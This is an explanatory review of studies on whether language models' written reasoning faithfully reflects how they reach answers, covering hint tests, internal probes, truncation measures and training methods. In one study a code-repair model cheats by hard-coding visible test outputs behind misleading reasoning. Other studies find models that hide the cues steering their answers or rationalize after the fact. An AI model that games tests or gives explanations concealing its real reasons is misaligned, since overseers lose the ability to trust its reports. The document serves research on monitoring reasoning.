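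To avoid counting ordinary mistakes, Arcuschin and colleagues flagged a pair only if accuracy on its two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points. The model also had to lean towards yes or no on that type of question, and the question it usually got wrong had to be the one whose correct answer went against this lean. These are some of the rates:

| Model | Flagged pairs (%) |
|---|---|
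| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, before chat training | 3.25 |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 2.09 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning | 0.04 |

The Llama results suggest that training on human approval is not the only source of the problem, although the two models are different versions. Reasoning models had some of the lowest rates, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that outcome rewards generally make models rationalize. But this test only detects rationalizations that lead to contradictory answers. A model that got every question right would score zero even if its reasoning did not influence its answers.

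Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that a change in wording might lead a model to recall different facts and then reason faithfully from those facts to a different answer. They think rationalization is the more likely explanation because models often changed the facts in ways that supported the answer they tended to give. For example, a model might give two release dates for the same film, each supporting its usual answer. The researchers could also partly detect this bias in the models' internal activity before the reasoning began.

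### Evidence from inside the model

Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, looked for such signs in three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. They labeled a response as motivated if the model switched to the hinted answer in the hint test. They then set aside responses whose reasoning mentioned the hint, and trained a probe to recognize motivated responses from the model's internal activity.

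The probe could predict whether the model's response would be motivated before the model had written a word. Given one motivated case and one other case, it ranked them correctly 65% to 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It is harder to distinguish a model that followed the hint from one that would have chosen the same answer anyway. On this task, the early probe did about as well as GPT-5-nano, a small language model that read the complete reasoning, and a probe applied after the reasoning did better than GPT-5-nano.

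Another probe predicted which answer the hint had suggested. On one set of four-option questions, using activity from a middle layer of a Qwen model, it was 99% accurate at the start of the reasoning. Halfway through, accuracy had fallen close to the 25% expected by chance, but it rose to 95% by the end. Mirtaheri and Belkin suggest that the model returns to the hinted choice as it approaches its answer.

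These results are consistent with a model deciding early and then justifying its decision, but they don't prove it. A model is probably easier to sway when it is unsure of the answer, so the early probe might detect uncertainty rather than a decision. The hint could also be recovered from inside the model when the model did not follow it, so its presence there doesn't prove that it influenced the answer. Mirtaheri and Belkin leave open whether the features their probes use help cause motivated reasoning.

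In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, which develops Claude, traced a computation more directly. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, one part of its internal process estimated the size of the sum while another worked out the last digit. When the researchers asked how it had reached 95, the model described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. Nisbett and Wilson's account of people suggests a possible reason. The model could have learned from written text how people explain addition, while its own method developed separately during training. A false account of this kind can arise without any reward for hiding the truth.

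### Does leaving out the cue make reasoning unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that the hint test does not distinguish unfaithful reasoning from incomplete reasoning. A short chain of thought has to leave things out, so it might omit the hint but still contain steps that helped produce the answer.

The hint test, run on three small models, classified at least 80% of the explanations as unfaithful. Those explanations were then put through other tests. One replaced the reasoning with three dots and checked whether the answer changed. Another trained the model to forget individual reasoning steps. For some models, more than half of the explanations that the hint test had classified as unfaithful were connected to the answer, according to at least one of these other tests.

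They also had the models write many responses to the same prompt. They reasoned that if a model omits a cue only for lack of space, some of its responses should mention it. With the professor cue, the chance that at least one of 16 responses mentioned it was close to 90% for one model and below 50% for the other two. When the cue was black squares or an answer hidden in the question's formatting, generating more responses made little difference.

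This is weak evidence that the usual response is merely incomplete. If each response independently has a 10% chance of mentioning the cue, the chance that at least one of 16 will do so is

1 − 0.9¹⁶ ≈ 0.81,

although 90% of responses still omit it. With a chance of 0.1% per response, the figure is only 1.6%. Zaman and Srivastava argue that the difference between cues counts against random reporting, but different rates of random reporting would produce a similar pattern.

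Their strongest evidence separates a cue's direct effect on the answer from its indirect effect through the model's reasoning. To measure the direct effect, they added the cue to the prompt but kept the reasoning the model had written without it. To measure the indirect effect, they removed the cue from the prompt but inserted the reasoning the model had written with it. In each case, they compared the probability of the cued answer with its probability when both the prompt and the reasoning came from the uncued version.

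With the professor cue, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for all three small models, so the cue influenced their answers partly through the reasoning text, even though that text didn't mention the professor. When the prompt's formatting revealed an answer, the direct effect was usually larger, which Zaman and Srivastava take as a sign of rationalization.

Their judge was poor at recognizing whether reasoning mentioned a cue. Only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. They repeated the tests that altered or removed reasoning, using only explanations that contained no words from the hint, and reached the same conclusions.

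Zaman and Srivastava are right that reasoning can omit a cue and still influence the answer. The loan recommendations depended heavily on reasoning that never cited nationality. But a reader of that reasoning would still be wrong about why the Canadian got the loan and the American did not. The hint test measures whether reasoning reveals a particular cause, which matters to anyone who relies on that reasoning to discover bias or cheating.

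A cue can also make the answer depend less on the reasoning. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) compared responses to 100 questions with and without a cue. At least one step mattered to the answer in 58% of the responses without the cue, but in only 15% of those with it. The responses with the cue are closer to rationalization in the strict sense, because most had no step that made a detectable difference. Cutting the reasoning short or altering it tests this dependence more directly, and *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) concludes that outcome rewards alone do not ensure that answers depend on the reasoning.

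## Whether the answer depends on the written reasoning

Researchers can also keep the prompt fixed, unlike in the hint test, and cut or alter the reasoning to see whether the answer changes. In the interest-rate example, they could stop the model after its first sentence about inflation, ask for a forecast, and compare it with the 80% the model gave after finishing its reasoning. If the early forecast is also 80%, the remaining sentences probably didn't affect it. If the model still presents those sentences as reasons for its forecast, they are a post-hoc rationalization.

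### Two measures

In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) use such cuts to measure the "causal importance" of reasoning. They cut the text after each token in turn and calculate how likely the model now is to give the answer it gave after the complete text. If p_k is this probability after the first k tokens and p_T is the probability after all T of them, then

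causal importance = (1/T) · Σ JS(p_k, p_T)

The sum covers every cut. JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how far apart two probabilities are:

JS(p, r) = H((p + r)/2) − [H(p) + H(r)]/2, where H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

A cut contributes zero when the two probabilities are equal. Suppose a model gives its eventual answer a probability of 10% throughout the first half of its reasoning and 90% throughout the second half. With base-2 logarithms, each cut in the first half contributes about 0.53 and each later cut contributes zero, so the score is about 0.27. If the probability is 90% throughout, the score is 0.

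The second measure, sufficiency, concerns whether someone else could get the answer from the text. Yu and colleagues delete the answer from the reasoning and have another model, GPT-4o-mini, follow what remains to a conclusion, once with the question and once without it. If t′ is the edited reasoning, q is the question and ŷ is the answer GPT-4o-mini gives, then

sufficiency = 1 if ŷ(q, t′) = ŷ(t′), and 0 otherwise

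Reasoning can pass the sufficiency test with steps missing, but reasoning that fails it is probably too vague to check. If a model settles on its answer first and then writes a clear derivation, the derivation will score high on sufficiency but low on causal importance.

### Forty tasks

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small chat model, on 40 tasks that included geometry, small sudokus, ciphers and transforming grids of numbers. A program scored only the final answer. Causal importance fell on 19 of the tasks and sufficiency fell on 17. By the end of training, causal importance was below 0.1 on 18 tasks.

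The reward therefore had no consistent effect in either direction. This fits the earlier calculation that an outcome reward puts no direct pressure on text that does not affect the answer. The starting point mattered more, since tasks with higher causal importance before training tended to rank higher afterwards too (a rank correlation of 0.40). The correlation was stronger for sufficiency (0.62).

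On geometry problems, the trained model wrote out slopes, equations and the point where two lines cross, and both measures rose. When it had to transform a grid of numbers, its accuracy improved, but its reasoning shrank to a general plan with no intermediate grids. On futoshiki, a number puzzle, a small Llama model's reasoning shrank to the words "reasoning process here", the placeholder from its instructions.

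To test whether writing out reasoning helped, Yu and colleagues trained a second copy of the model to answer each task directly. On tasks where both measures ended below 0.15, the copy that wrote reasoning was on average about 5 percentage points less accurate than the one that answered directly. On the remaining tasks, it was 18 points more accurate. The two measures therefore help identify tasks where written reasoning is useful.

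Causal importance and sufficiency both rose reliably only where training improved accuracy by more than 50 points. With smaller gains, sufficiency fell on 63% of tasks. The 50-point cutoff comes from one set of results and may not hold generally. Across all the tasks, gains in accuracy correlated with gains in sufficiency at 0.57, but with gains in causal importance at only 0.17, which was not statistically significant. On the hardest problems in MATH, a collection of competition mathematics, accuracy rose by 45 points, from 11% to 56%, while causal importance rose from 0.23 to 0.51 and sufficiency from 0.23 to 0.42.

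Low scores might mean that a task needs no reasoning, or that the model cannot write any reasoning that helps. Yu and colleagues investigated this with eight tasks on which both measures had ended near zero. A stronger model, o3-mini, wrote worked solutions, and the small model learned to imitate the reasoning in them, without the final answers, before the usual training began. These are the approximate scores at the end:

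| Worked solutions | Causal importance | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | Below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18 to 0.28 | 0.45 to 0.5 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Accuracy levelled off at about 30% without the worked solutions and reached roughly 50% to 63% with the larger sets of them, so reasoning could help on these tasks. The model had learned to get some answers right without reasoning, and the outcome reward could not select good reasoning that the model never wrote.

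### Models that look at pictures

Outcome training can also weaken the link by making the model better at answering directly. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Of Chains and Gains*, studied models that describe a photograph's quality and then score it. The training rewarded scores that agreed with people's average ratings, and no reward depended on the description's content.

Li and colleagues then replaced each description with one the same model had written for a different image, or with meaningless filler of the same length. The table shows the rank correlation between the models' scores and people's ratings on one set of images. In model names, 7B means 7 billion parameters.

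| Model | Own description | Another image's description | Filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, before training | 0.601 | 0.053 | 0.651 |
| 7B, rewarded for closeness to the rating | 0.893 | 0.809 | 0.893 |
| 7B, rewarded for ranking images correctly | 0.931 | 0.920 | 0.930 |
| 32B, before training | 0.576 | −0.038 | 0.593 |
| 32B, rewarded for closeness to the rating | 0.819 | 0.393 | 0.806 |

Before training, the models followed the wrong description and ignored the image. After training, the 7B models mostly followed the image. The trained 32B model was in between, and its scores still agreed better with ratings of the other image (0.667) than with ratings of the image it was given.

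Training did make the descriptions more useful. When the untrained 7B model used descriptions from the copy rewarded for closeness, its correlation with people's ratings rose from 0.601 to 0.876. But the trained copy depended little on this improvement, since it did almost as well with the untrained model's descriptions (0.879) as with its own (0.893). The trained 32B model depended more on its own descriptions, and its correlation fell from 0.819 to 0.659 when it used the untrained model's.

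An outcome reward can strengthen any way of getting from the prompt to the right answer, including one that has nothing to do with the task. In another experiment, Li and colleagues added a neutral sentence to each prompt. For about 90% of the training images, they repeated the sentence eight times if people had rated the image highly and wrote it once if they had not. The trained model had a correlation of 0.891 on test images that followed this pattern and 0.594 when the pattern was reversed. A model trained on prompts of random length scored about 0.82 in both cases.

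*On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* examines five 7B models trained with reinforcement learning to reason about images. Zhao, Shah and colleagues inserted a blank or uninformative reasoning section to make the models answer immediately. In 25 comparisons, accuracy never fell by more than 2.25 points and twice rose by more than 5, but the models became less certain of their answers.

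However, accuracy dropped substantially when Zhao and colleagues started the reasoning with a false statement about the image. Adding "but I think" after the statement recovered some of the lost accuracy. A misleading start could therefore change the models' answers even though they didn't need the written reasoning.

Some models gave the right answer even though their reasoning had concluded in favour of a different option. Zhao and colleagues call agreement between the reasoning and the answer "faithfulness", and it declined during training in their experiments. Disagreement is good evidence that the written conclusion did not determine the answer, but agreement is much weaker evidence that it did, because a rationalization would also agree with the answer. The models that best withstood the false statements also contradicted their own reasoning most often, so in this case depending less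 on the written reasoning protected them when it was bad.

### What low dependence can mean

A low score for causal importance may mean only that the model settled on its answer early. Suppose the probability of the answer jumps from 10% to 90% after a tenth of the reasoning. Only a tenth of the cuts then make a difference, so the score is about 0.05. The first few sentences may have determined the answer completely, but the score is low because it also averages over cuts in the long text after them.

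The reasoning can also be redundant without being a rationalization. Suppose a model works out 17 × 24 in writing and takes its answer, 408, from the last line. If a researcher deletes the written steps, the model may recalculate 408 from the question, even though its original answer came from the deleted text. A better test would replace the steps with a version that ends in 418 and check whether the model gives 418 as its answer.

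In the image experiments, the result depends heavily on how the descriptions are altered. The untrained models appear not to depend on their descriptions at all when filler replaces them, but almost completely when descriptions from other images do. Removing text tests whether the model needs it, while replacing it with misleading text tests whether the text can change the answer. A claim that the answer doesn't depend on the written reasoning is much stronger if both tests support it, as they nearly do for the trained 7B models.

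Cutting the text can also create an input unlike anything the model normally encounters, so its response may be a poor guide to ordinary use. For example, Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, used Qwen3-8B to follow a group conversation and decide whether an assistant should speak or stay silent. Without reasoning, the model spoke at 98.9% of the moments when it should have stayed silent, compared with 23.2% with reasoning.

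The content of the written reasoning affected the model's decisions, but less than the effect of cutting it short suggested. Cutting it short changed many decisions, but even more changed when Mendi and Bent filled the gap with neutral text of the same length. Disturbing the reasoning in any way pushed the model back towards its habit of speaking. Mendi and Bent therefore compared inputs that kept the first half of the real reasoning with inputs that contained only filler. The real text consistently pulled decisions back towards those the model had made after its full reasoning.

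Evidence from inside the model also counts against rationalization in this task. Before the model began to reason, a probe predicted its decision only slightly better than a program that read the conversation. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the probe scored 0.664 and the program 0.631. The probe did no better three quarters of the way through the reasoning, but reached 0.976 at the end. When Mendi and Bent trained a copy to decide without reasoning, a probe predicted its decision from the prompt almost perfectly (0.997). The late decision in the reasoning model was clearest with short, reconstructed conversations, and with full conversations the probe detected a modest sign of the decision earlier.

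Tests of whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning can rank models differently from tests of whether that reasoning discloses what influenced the answer. In *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, Jia, Benton and Easley compared two models on questions where a hint had changed the answer. Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint's influence in 89.4% of cases and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B in 54.3%. But when the answer could no longer draw on the reasoning, Qwen3-8B's answers shifted less than DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B's. Jia and colleagues treat this as a flaw in the measure that cuts the answer off from the reasoning. Another possible explanation is that a model can report a hint without needing the report to reach its answer.

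### Correct steps that may not matter

Wen and colleagues found that outcome rewards made correct mathematical reasoning more common. Their finding and these results can both hold, because reasoning can become more correct while the answer depends on it less. The image descriptions similarly became more useful to another model, even though the 7B model that wrote them could by then answer without them.

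The type of task probably explains part of the difference too. Difficult math problems are rarely solved without intermediate steps, so good steps lead to right answers more often than bad ones, and training can select them. This fits the increases Yu and colleagues found on the hardest MATH problems. On tasks a model can answer just as well without written reasoning, good steps have no such advantage.

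Even the correctness of the reasoning does not always improve. In *FaithRL*, Gui, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer questions by combining facts from several documents. For example, a question might ask where a film's director was born, when one document names the director and another gives the birthplace. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, ordinary outcome training raised the average share of correct responses on three tests from 67.8% to 82.8%, but the share of reasoning steps supported by the necessary documents did not improve meaningfully. Perhaps sound steps had too small an advantage in this task for training to select them, but Gui and colleagues did not measure that advantage.

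### Paying for dependence

If outcome rewards do not make a model use its reasoning, developers could reward that directly. Yu and colleagues tried adding each of their measures to the reward for a correct answer:

reward = outcome reward + α × sufficiency

reward = outcome reward + β × causal importance

To save computation, the researchers estimated causal importance from ten segments of the text instead of every token. With α or β set to 1, the added reward raised the measure it targeted and generally the other one too, while final accuracy stayed about the same. The reasoning also contained more concrete steps and calculations. On tasks the model could hardly do, the added rewards did not reliably improve accuracy, since they supplied no information about how to do the task.

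A model could cheat on the sufficiency reward by repeating the question in its reasoning, because GPT-4o-mini would then have the question both times. To check for this, Yu and colleagues also deleted paraphrases of the question before scoring, and the gains remained.

The reward for causal importance is largest when the answer stays unlikely until the end of the text, so a model could earn more simply by delaying its conclusion. Sufficiency also rose, which suggests that the text did become more informative. But Yu and colleagues did not compare cutting the reasoning with replacing it with filler, so some of the dependence they measured may have been on the presence of a reasoning section rather than its content.

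This is the problem that Mendi and Bent suspect in their own attempt. They used the reward

r = correct × (1 + 0.3 × dep)

Here "correct" is 1 for a right decision and 0 for a wrong one, and "dep" is 1 if cutting the reasoning changes the decision and 0 otherwise. On a score that gives equal weight to speaking and staying silent, the model scored 0.536 before training, 0.549 after training with this reward, and 0.520 after training with a reward for correct decisions alone. These differences were no larger than those between repeated runs with the same reward. The bonus did not improve the dependence it targeted or the other signs of faithfulness.

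The filler experiment suggests an explanation for the null result. Cutting the reasoning tends to make this model speak, whatever the reasoning contained. When silence is right, the model can therefore earn the bonus just by needing some uninterrupted text, whatever it says, before it can stay silent. Mendi and Bent did not show that the model learned to exploit this, so the explanation is unconfirmed.

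Weak training may also have contributed. In the original setup, every response to a prompt earned the same reward in about 15 of every 16 groups, so those groups gave the model nothing to learn from. Mendi and Bent increased the variety of responses, which provided an estimated five to ten times more signal, but decisions did not improve beyond the earlier level. That run tested how well the model made decisions and does not settle whether a better reward could make its reasoning matter more.

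A reward that compared real reasoning with filler would at least favor reasoning for its content. It would not guarantee an honest explanation, because a model's answer can depend on misleading text, as in the loan experiment.

### Limiting what the answer can draw on

Jia and colleagues leave the rewards alone and change the training update. Information from the prompt can reach the answer directly or by way of the reasoning, and ordinary training strengthens whichever route earns reward. They tried four ways to favour the route through the reasoning:

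- The update mask stops the answer from drawing directly on the prompt while the program calculates the update.
- The gradient mask leaves that calculation unchanged but stops the update from strengthening direct connections between the prompt and the answer.
- CoT Gradient lets only the positions of the reasoning tokens contribute directly to changes in the model's internal numbers.
- FACT distorts the model's internal representation of the prompt during the update, which makes direct reliance on it less useful.

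The model can still see the whole prompt when it writes responses, both in training and afterwards.

They first trained a small model on arithmetic problems with a hint that was right 75% of the time, so copying the hint was enough to score about 75%. With ordinary training, the model followed wrong hints more and more often but seldom mentioned them. All four methods substantially increased how often the hint appeared in the reasoning, and CoT Gradient also gave much higher accuracy when the hint was wrong.

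To check that these mentions had some influence, Jia and colleagues changed the hint's value either in the prompt or in the reasoning and compared how far the answer's probabilities moved. They calculated

(C − P) / (C + P),

where C is the size of the shift after a change in the reasoning and P is the size of the shift after a change in the prompt. The result is positive if the reasoning matters more. It became increasingly negative during ordinary training, but stayed near or above zero with the two masks and CoT Gradient. This is better evidence than the mentions alone.

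In a second task, the model had to repair faulty programs and earned reward for passing tests it could see. With every method, it often cheated by listing the expected output for each visible test, and only about 32% of its programs passed hidden tests. After ordinary training, the reasoning almost never revealed the cheating. It revealed the cheating much more often with CoT Gradient, the update mask and FACT, but not with the gradient mask.

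A model's reasoning can reveal cheating without admitting it. In one example from the model trained with FACT, the reasoning describes genuine bugs, introduces a "corrected version" and then lists the test answers. A reader can see the cheat in the code, but the explanation around it is misleading. Jia and colleagues counted a response as revealing the cheat if the listed answers appeared in its reasoning. A separate judge that looked for an explicit sign of the strategy found the same general pattern.

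CoT Gradient also had some effect on a problem absent from training. Jia and colleagues used it to train a 7B model on mathematics without hints, then added wrong hints in a test. The model followed the hints about as often as one with ordinary training, and was equally accurate without them. But as ordinary training went on, the reasoning behind answers that followed a hint became less likely to reveal the hint's influence, while with CoT Gradient that influence stayed visible. The two masks required too much computation to test at this scale.

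### Removing surplus text and checking steps

Another approach is to discourage models from writing more reasoning after the answer is settled. Parekh and Goyal (2026), in *Drop the Act*, call such text "reasoning theater". Their method, ProFIL, first stops a model after each reasoning step and makes it answer. They treat the first step that yields the correct answer as the point of commitment, and every later step as theater. They then train a probe to recognize the theater steps from a model's internal activity.

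During reinforcement learning, a response gets no reward if the probe's average estimate of theater is too high, even if the answer is right. The probe reads the internal activity of a fixed copy of the original model as that copy processes the response, so the model in training can't distort the estimate by changing its own internal activity. It could still learn wording that distorts the estimate.

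The table compares ProFIL with ordinary outcome training. For ToolUse, the theater figure is the average share of a response's planning blocks that the probe flagged. For the other tests, it is the share of responses.

| Test | Theater, ordinary (%) | Theater, ProFIL (%) | Accuracy, ordinary (%) | Accuracy, ProFIL (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.6 | 0.0 | 77.8 | 83.0 |
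| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 26.7 | 7.6 | 21.4 | 18.3 |
| ToolUse (choosing software tools) | 52.7 | 46.8 | 52.9 | 55.9 |
| MMLU-Redux (general knowledge) | 1.6 | 0.8 | 62.4 | 62.4 |

The largest reduction was in programming. On GSM8K, theater fell to zero, a drop of three responses out of 500. Parekh and Goyal emphasize that programming accuracy peaked at 37% during training with ProFIL, against 30% without it, but in their table the final model trained with ProFIL is less accurate than the one trained without it. They trained each version only once, so chance differences between runs could explain some of these results.

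The same probe shaped the training and measured the result, so an independent check matters. GPT-4.1, without access to the probe's scores, judged 73% of ProFIL's programming responses faithful, compared with 49% after ordinary training. A length penalty shortened the reasoning on programming problems but raised the share of theater from 26.7% to 37.4%, so it evidently did not remove surplus text selectively.

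ProFIL makes the remaining text more relevant, but that text may still not cause the answer. If a model's answer is fixed before it writes anything, ProFIL can shorten a long rationalization to a brief one. In the earlier example, where the answer settles after a tenth of the text, deleting the rest would raise the causal importance score from about 0.05 to about 0.53 without changing how the model reached its answer. Some of the deleted text might also have been useful for checking, since the early answer was not guaranteed to be correct.

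Gui and colleagues reward individual steps instead. A verifier checks whether each step relies only on the documents that the question requires. Training reinforces only the supported steps in responses that do better than average, and discourages only the unsupported steps in those that do worse. A model can therefore learn from a sound first step even when its final answer is wrong.

FaithRL also changes the outcome reward. If the original model answers a share x₀ of questions correctly and a share y₀ wrongly, a correct answer earns y₀, a wrong one loses x₀, and an unnecessary "I don't know" earns nothing. For a model that starts with 59% right and 16% wrong, answering is worthwhile only if its chance p of being right satisfies

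0.16p > 0.59(1 − p),

which means that p must be above about 79%.

With the complete method, the share of supported steps in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's reasoning rose from 51.4% to 82.5% during training. The model averaged 82.4% correct responses, close to the 82.8% it reached with ordinary outcome training, but its share of wrong answers was 7.3% instead of 14.4%. Most of that reduction came from the new outcome reward, which lowered wrong answers to 8.8% by itself, while checking the steps alone lowered them only to 12.0%.

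The documents can support a step that had no influence on the answer. The model could have learned the director's birthplace in training, settled on its answer immediately and then cited both documents correctly, and the verifier would still approve every step. Gui and colleagues did not cut or alter the reasoning to measure how often this happens, so their results show that the reasoning is better supported but not whether it influenced the answers.

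The method also needs a list of the documents that each question requires. The people who write a question about a film director can supply that list, but nobody knows in advance which facts will matter for next month's interest-rate decision. A list made after the meeting would include the collapsed lender. A verifier with that list would mark down a model for relying on the inflation figures, even if they were the best evidence available at the time of the forecast.

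## Models trained on forecasts of real events

Developers usually train forecasting models on outcomes alone. This makes forecasting the hardest test of whether such training improves reasoning, because each question has a single outcome, which may have depended on luck. But developers can test the trained model on events that happened after its training questions closed. If the model learned only to produce explanations that fit past events, it should forecast these later events no better than it did before training.

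The thesis *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* illustrates the noise with a die roll. If the die lands on six, training on that roll favours a 100% forecast for six over the correct one of about 17%, just as the rate cut favoured the 80% forecast.

An experiment in the thesis measured how much this noise interferes with learning, using a model with 1.5 billion parameters and school mathematics problems with answers between 25 and 75. One version of the training rewarded the right answer. Another treated the answer as a probability, so if the answer was 40, the program set the target to 100 with a 40% chance and to 0 otherwise. A third rewarded only the format. The model trained on random targets ended up closer to the model trained on right answers in one run, but closer to the model that had learned only the format in another run with different random draws. Luck in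 the training outcomes can therefore greatly affect how much a model learns.

The thesis then used prediction-market prices as targets instead of outcomes. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* that prices are the better target when there are few similar events to learn from, and outcomes when there are many. Suppose the true chance of a rate cut is 55% at each of N similar meetings. The share of meetings that end in a cut will typically miss 55% by √(0.55 × 0.45 / N), which is about 50 percentage points for one meeting and 5 points for 100. A market price that is always 5 points too high is therefore a much more accurate estimate of the chance than one outcome, but only about as accurate as the average of 100 outcomes. A model trained only on prices would also learn the market's mistakes.

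### Ranked forecasts from Polymarket

Turtel and colleagues trained on outcomes directly. Their 2025 experiment with preference pairs used 9,800 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket that closed between July and mid-December 2024. For each question, a model read a summary of recent news and wrote a response ending in a probability, then had up to four more attempts to produce a different probability. This produced two different forecasts for 9,427 questions, and they ranked each pair by distance from the outcome.

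They did this with two models of 14 billion parameters, Phi-4 and a small version of DeepSeek-R1. Training might have helped these models just by exposing them to more news. To check, Turtel and colleagues trained a control copy of each model on the same pairs but chose the preferred response at random. They then tested every version on 2,300 questions that closed between 25 December 2024 and 23 January 2025:

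| Model | Preferred responses in training | Average Brier score | Forecasts scoring below 0.05 (%) | Forecasts scoring above 0.5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | No training | 0.221 | 21.0 | 7.3 |
| Phi-4 | Random | 0.214 | 20.4 | 6.4 |
| Phi-4 | Closer to the outcome | 0.200 | 35.7 | 8.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | No training | 0.212 | 23.2 | 7.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | Random | 0.212 | 23.1 | 7.6 |
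| DeepSeek-R1 14B | Closer to the outcome | 0.197 | 32.8 | 8.5 |

Both models did significantly better than their controls and came close to the 0.196 scored by GPT-4o, a much larger model. Phi-4 showed a third of its improvement even when trained on random preferences. Turtel and colleagues suggest that Phi-4 learned from the news articles, because its original training data ended earlier than DeepSeek-R1's.

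This is good evidence that some of what the models learned from the outcomes carried over to later events. The models went through the same pairs four or five times before accuracy levelled off, so they may have memorized some old outcomes, but this would not have helped them with new questions.

The models may have improved without learning to reason better. If most questions on Polymarket end in "no", for example, a model could improve just by lowering its forecasts. Xu and colleagues note that outcome rewards may encourage a model to rely on such base rates. The control does not rule this out, because random preferences contain no information about how often events happen. Turtel and colleagues scored only the probabilities, so they did not test whether the written reasons had improved or whether the forecasts depended on them.

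### The pull towards extreme forecasts

A forecast scores below 0.05 if it is within about 22 percentage points of the outcome, and above 0.5 if it misses by more than about 71. Training on outcomes raised the share of forecasts in each of these two ranges for both models, so many forecasts must have moved away from 50%. Ranking should have this effect, since it favours a forecast of 95% over one of 70% even when the true chance is 70%.

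But moving forecasts away from 50% is a mistake only if they become more extreme than the evidence supports. Suppose that events a model gives a 70% chance happen 85% of the time. The average Brier score for these forecasts is 0.15, and none scores below 0.05 or above 0.5. If training raises them all to 85%, the average improves to 0.1275, with 85% of the forecasts now scoring below 0.05 and 15% above 0.5.

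Both shares rise in this example, as they did in the experiment, but the new forecasts are well calibrated, meaning events happen about as often as the stated probabilities imply. The forecasts are no longer too cautious, but they are no better at distinguishing more likely events from less likely ones.

The result is therefore in the predicted direction, but Turtel and colleagues did not report calibration for this experiment, so we can't tell whether the models became overconfident. Any overconfidence was too small to cancel the improvement in the models' average scores.

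Lee and colleagues treat forecasts near 0% or 100% as a likely sign that a model isn't searching and reasoning properly. That inference seems too strong for questions that the news has almost settled. It is more plausible for questions the model has already trained on, because the model may forecast 100% after memorizing the outcome.

### Rewarding the probability itself

A reward based on a proper scoring rule should not create the same incentive, because it penalizes a wrong forecast more the more confident it was. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B with the logarithmic score as the reward, on 5,120 automatically generated questions with forecast dates from July 2024 to January 2025. They tested it on 500 more generated questions and 293 that people had written for Metaculus, all with forecast dates in February 2025 or later.

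They also measured calibration error. They grouped forecasts by probability, compared the average forecast in each group with how often the events happened, and averaged the gaps.

| Model | Brier score, generated questions | Calibration error, generated questions | Brier score, Metaculus | Calibration error, Metaculus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B before training | 0.243 | 0.173 | 0.247 | 0.218 |
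| The same, median of seven forecasts | 0.248 | 0.186 | 0.239 | 0.229 |
| Qwen3-32B after training | 0.198 | 0.060 | 0.179 | 0.104 |
| Qwen3-235B, a larger model | 0.226 | 0.170 | 0.211 | 0.191 |

Before training, Qwen3-32B was barely better than a forecaster who always predicts 50%. Training improved its forecasts and their calibration on both sets, and the trained model outperformed a model seven times its size.

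But better calibration doesn't require better reasoning. On the Metaculus questions, miscalibration accounted for at least roughly 0.047 (the square of the average gap between forecast probabilities and observed frequencies) of the original Brier score. Someone who knew the gaps could have removed that part by adjusting only the final probabilities. Training lowered the score by 0.068, so such adjustments could explain much of the improvement.

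Xu and colleagues recommend comparing outcome training with a separate program that only corrects finished forecasts, using the same data and computing power for both. Otherwise, they warn, people may credit training with solving a problem that a simpler correction could solve. They cite one such program that did better than a model trained specifically to forecast.

### Questions that are harder to get right by luck

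In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce the influence of luck by changing the type of question. They point out that incorrect reasoning still has about a 50% chance of reaching the right answer to a yes-or-no question, so the reward often reinforces it. They had language models turn news articles into questions with short answers, such as who would be confirmed as Ukraine's new prime minister by 17 July 2025. They then trained a model called OpenForecaster on about 52,000 such questions from articles published up to April 2025.

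A wild guess at such a question is seldom right. Suppose sound reasoning gives the right answer 20% of the time and storytelling 2% of the time. Each round of selection would then multiply the odds in favour of sound reasoning by 10, compared with 1.2 in the earlier example, where the success rates were 60% and 50%.

OpenForecaster gives an answer and a probability q that the answer is right. Part of its reward is a version of the Brier score, equal to 1 − (1 − q)² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one. If the answer has a chance c of being right, the expected value of this part is

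c[1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − c)q² = 2cq − q².

The expected reward is highest, at c², when q equals c, so the model does best by reporting its probability honestly. On hard questions, however, the model has little to gain from looking for a better guess. Raising the chance of being right from 5% to 10% raises the expected reward only from 0.0025 to 0.01. Adding 1 to the reward for a right answer changes these figures to 0.0525 and 0.11. Chandak and colleagues found that using the Brier part alone discouraged exploration on hard questions, while rewarding only right answers made calibration worse, so they combined the two.

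Rewarding fit can go wrong when training questions hint at their own answers. Some of the draft questions written for Chandak and colleagues' study did this, and when they trained a model without removing the hints, it became worse at forecasting, possibly because it had learned to rely on them. Relying on hints fits the training outcomes very well but is useless for a real forecast.

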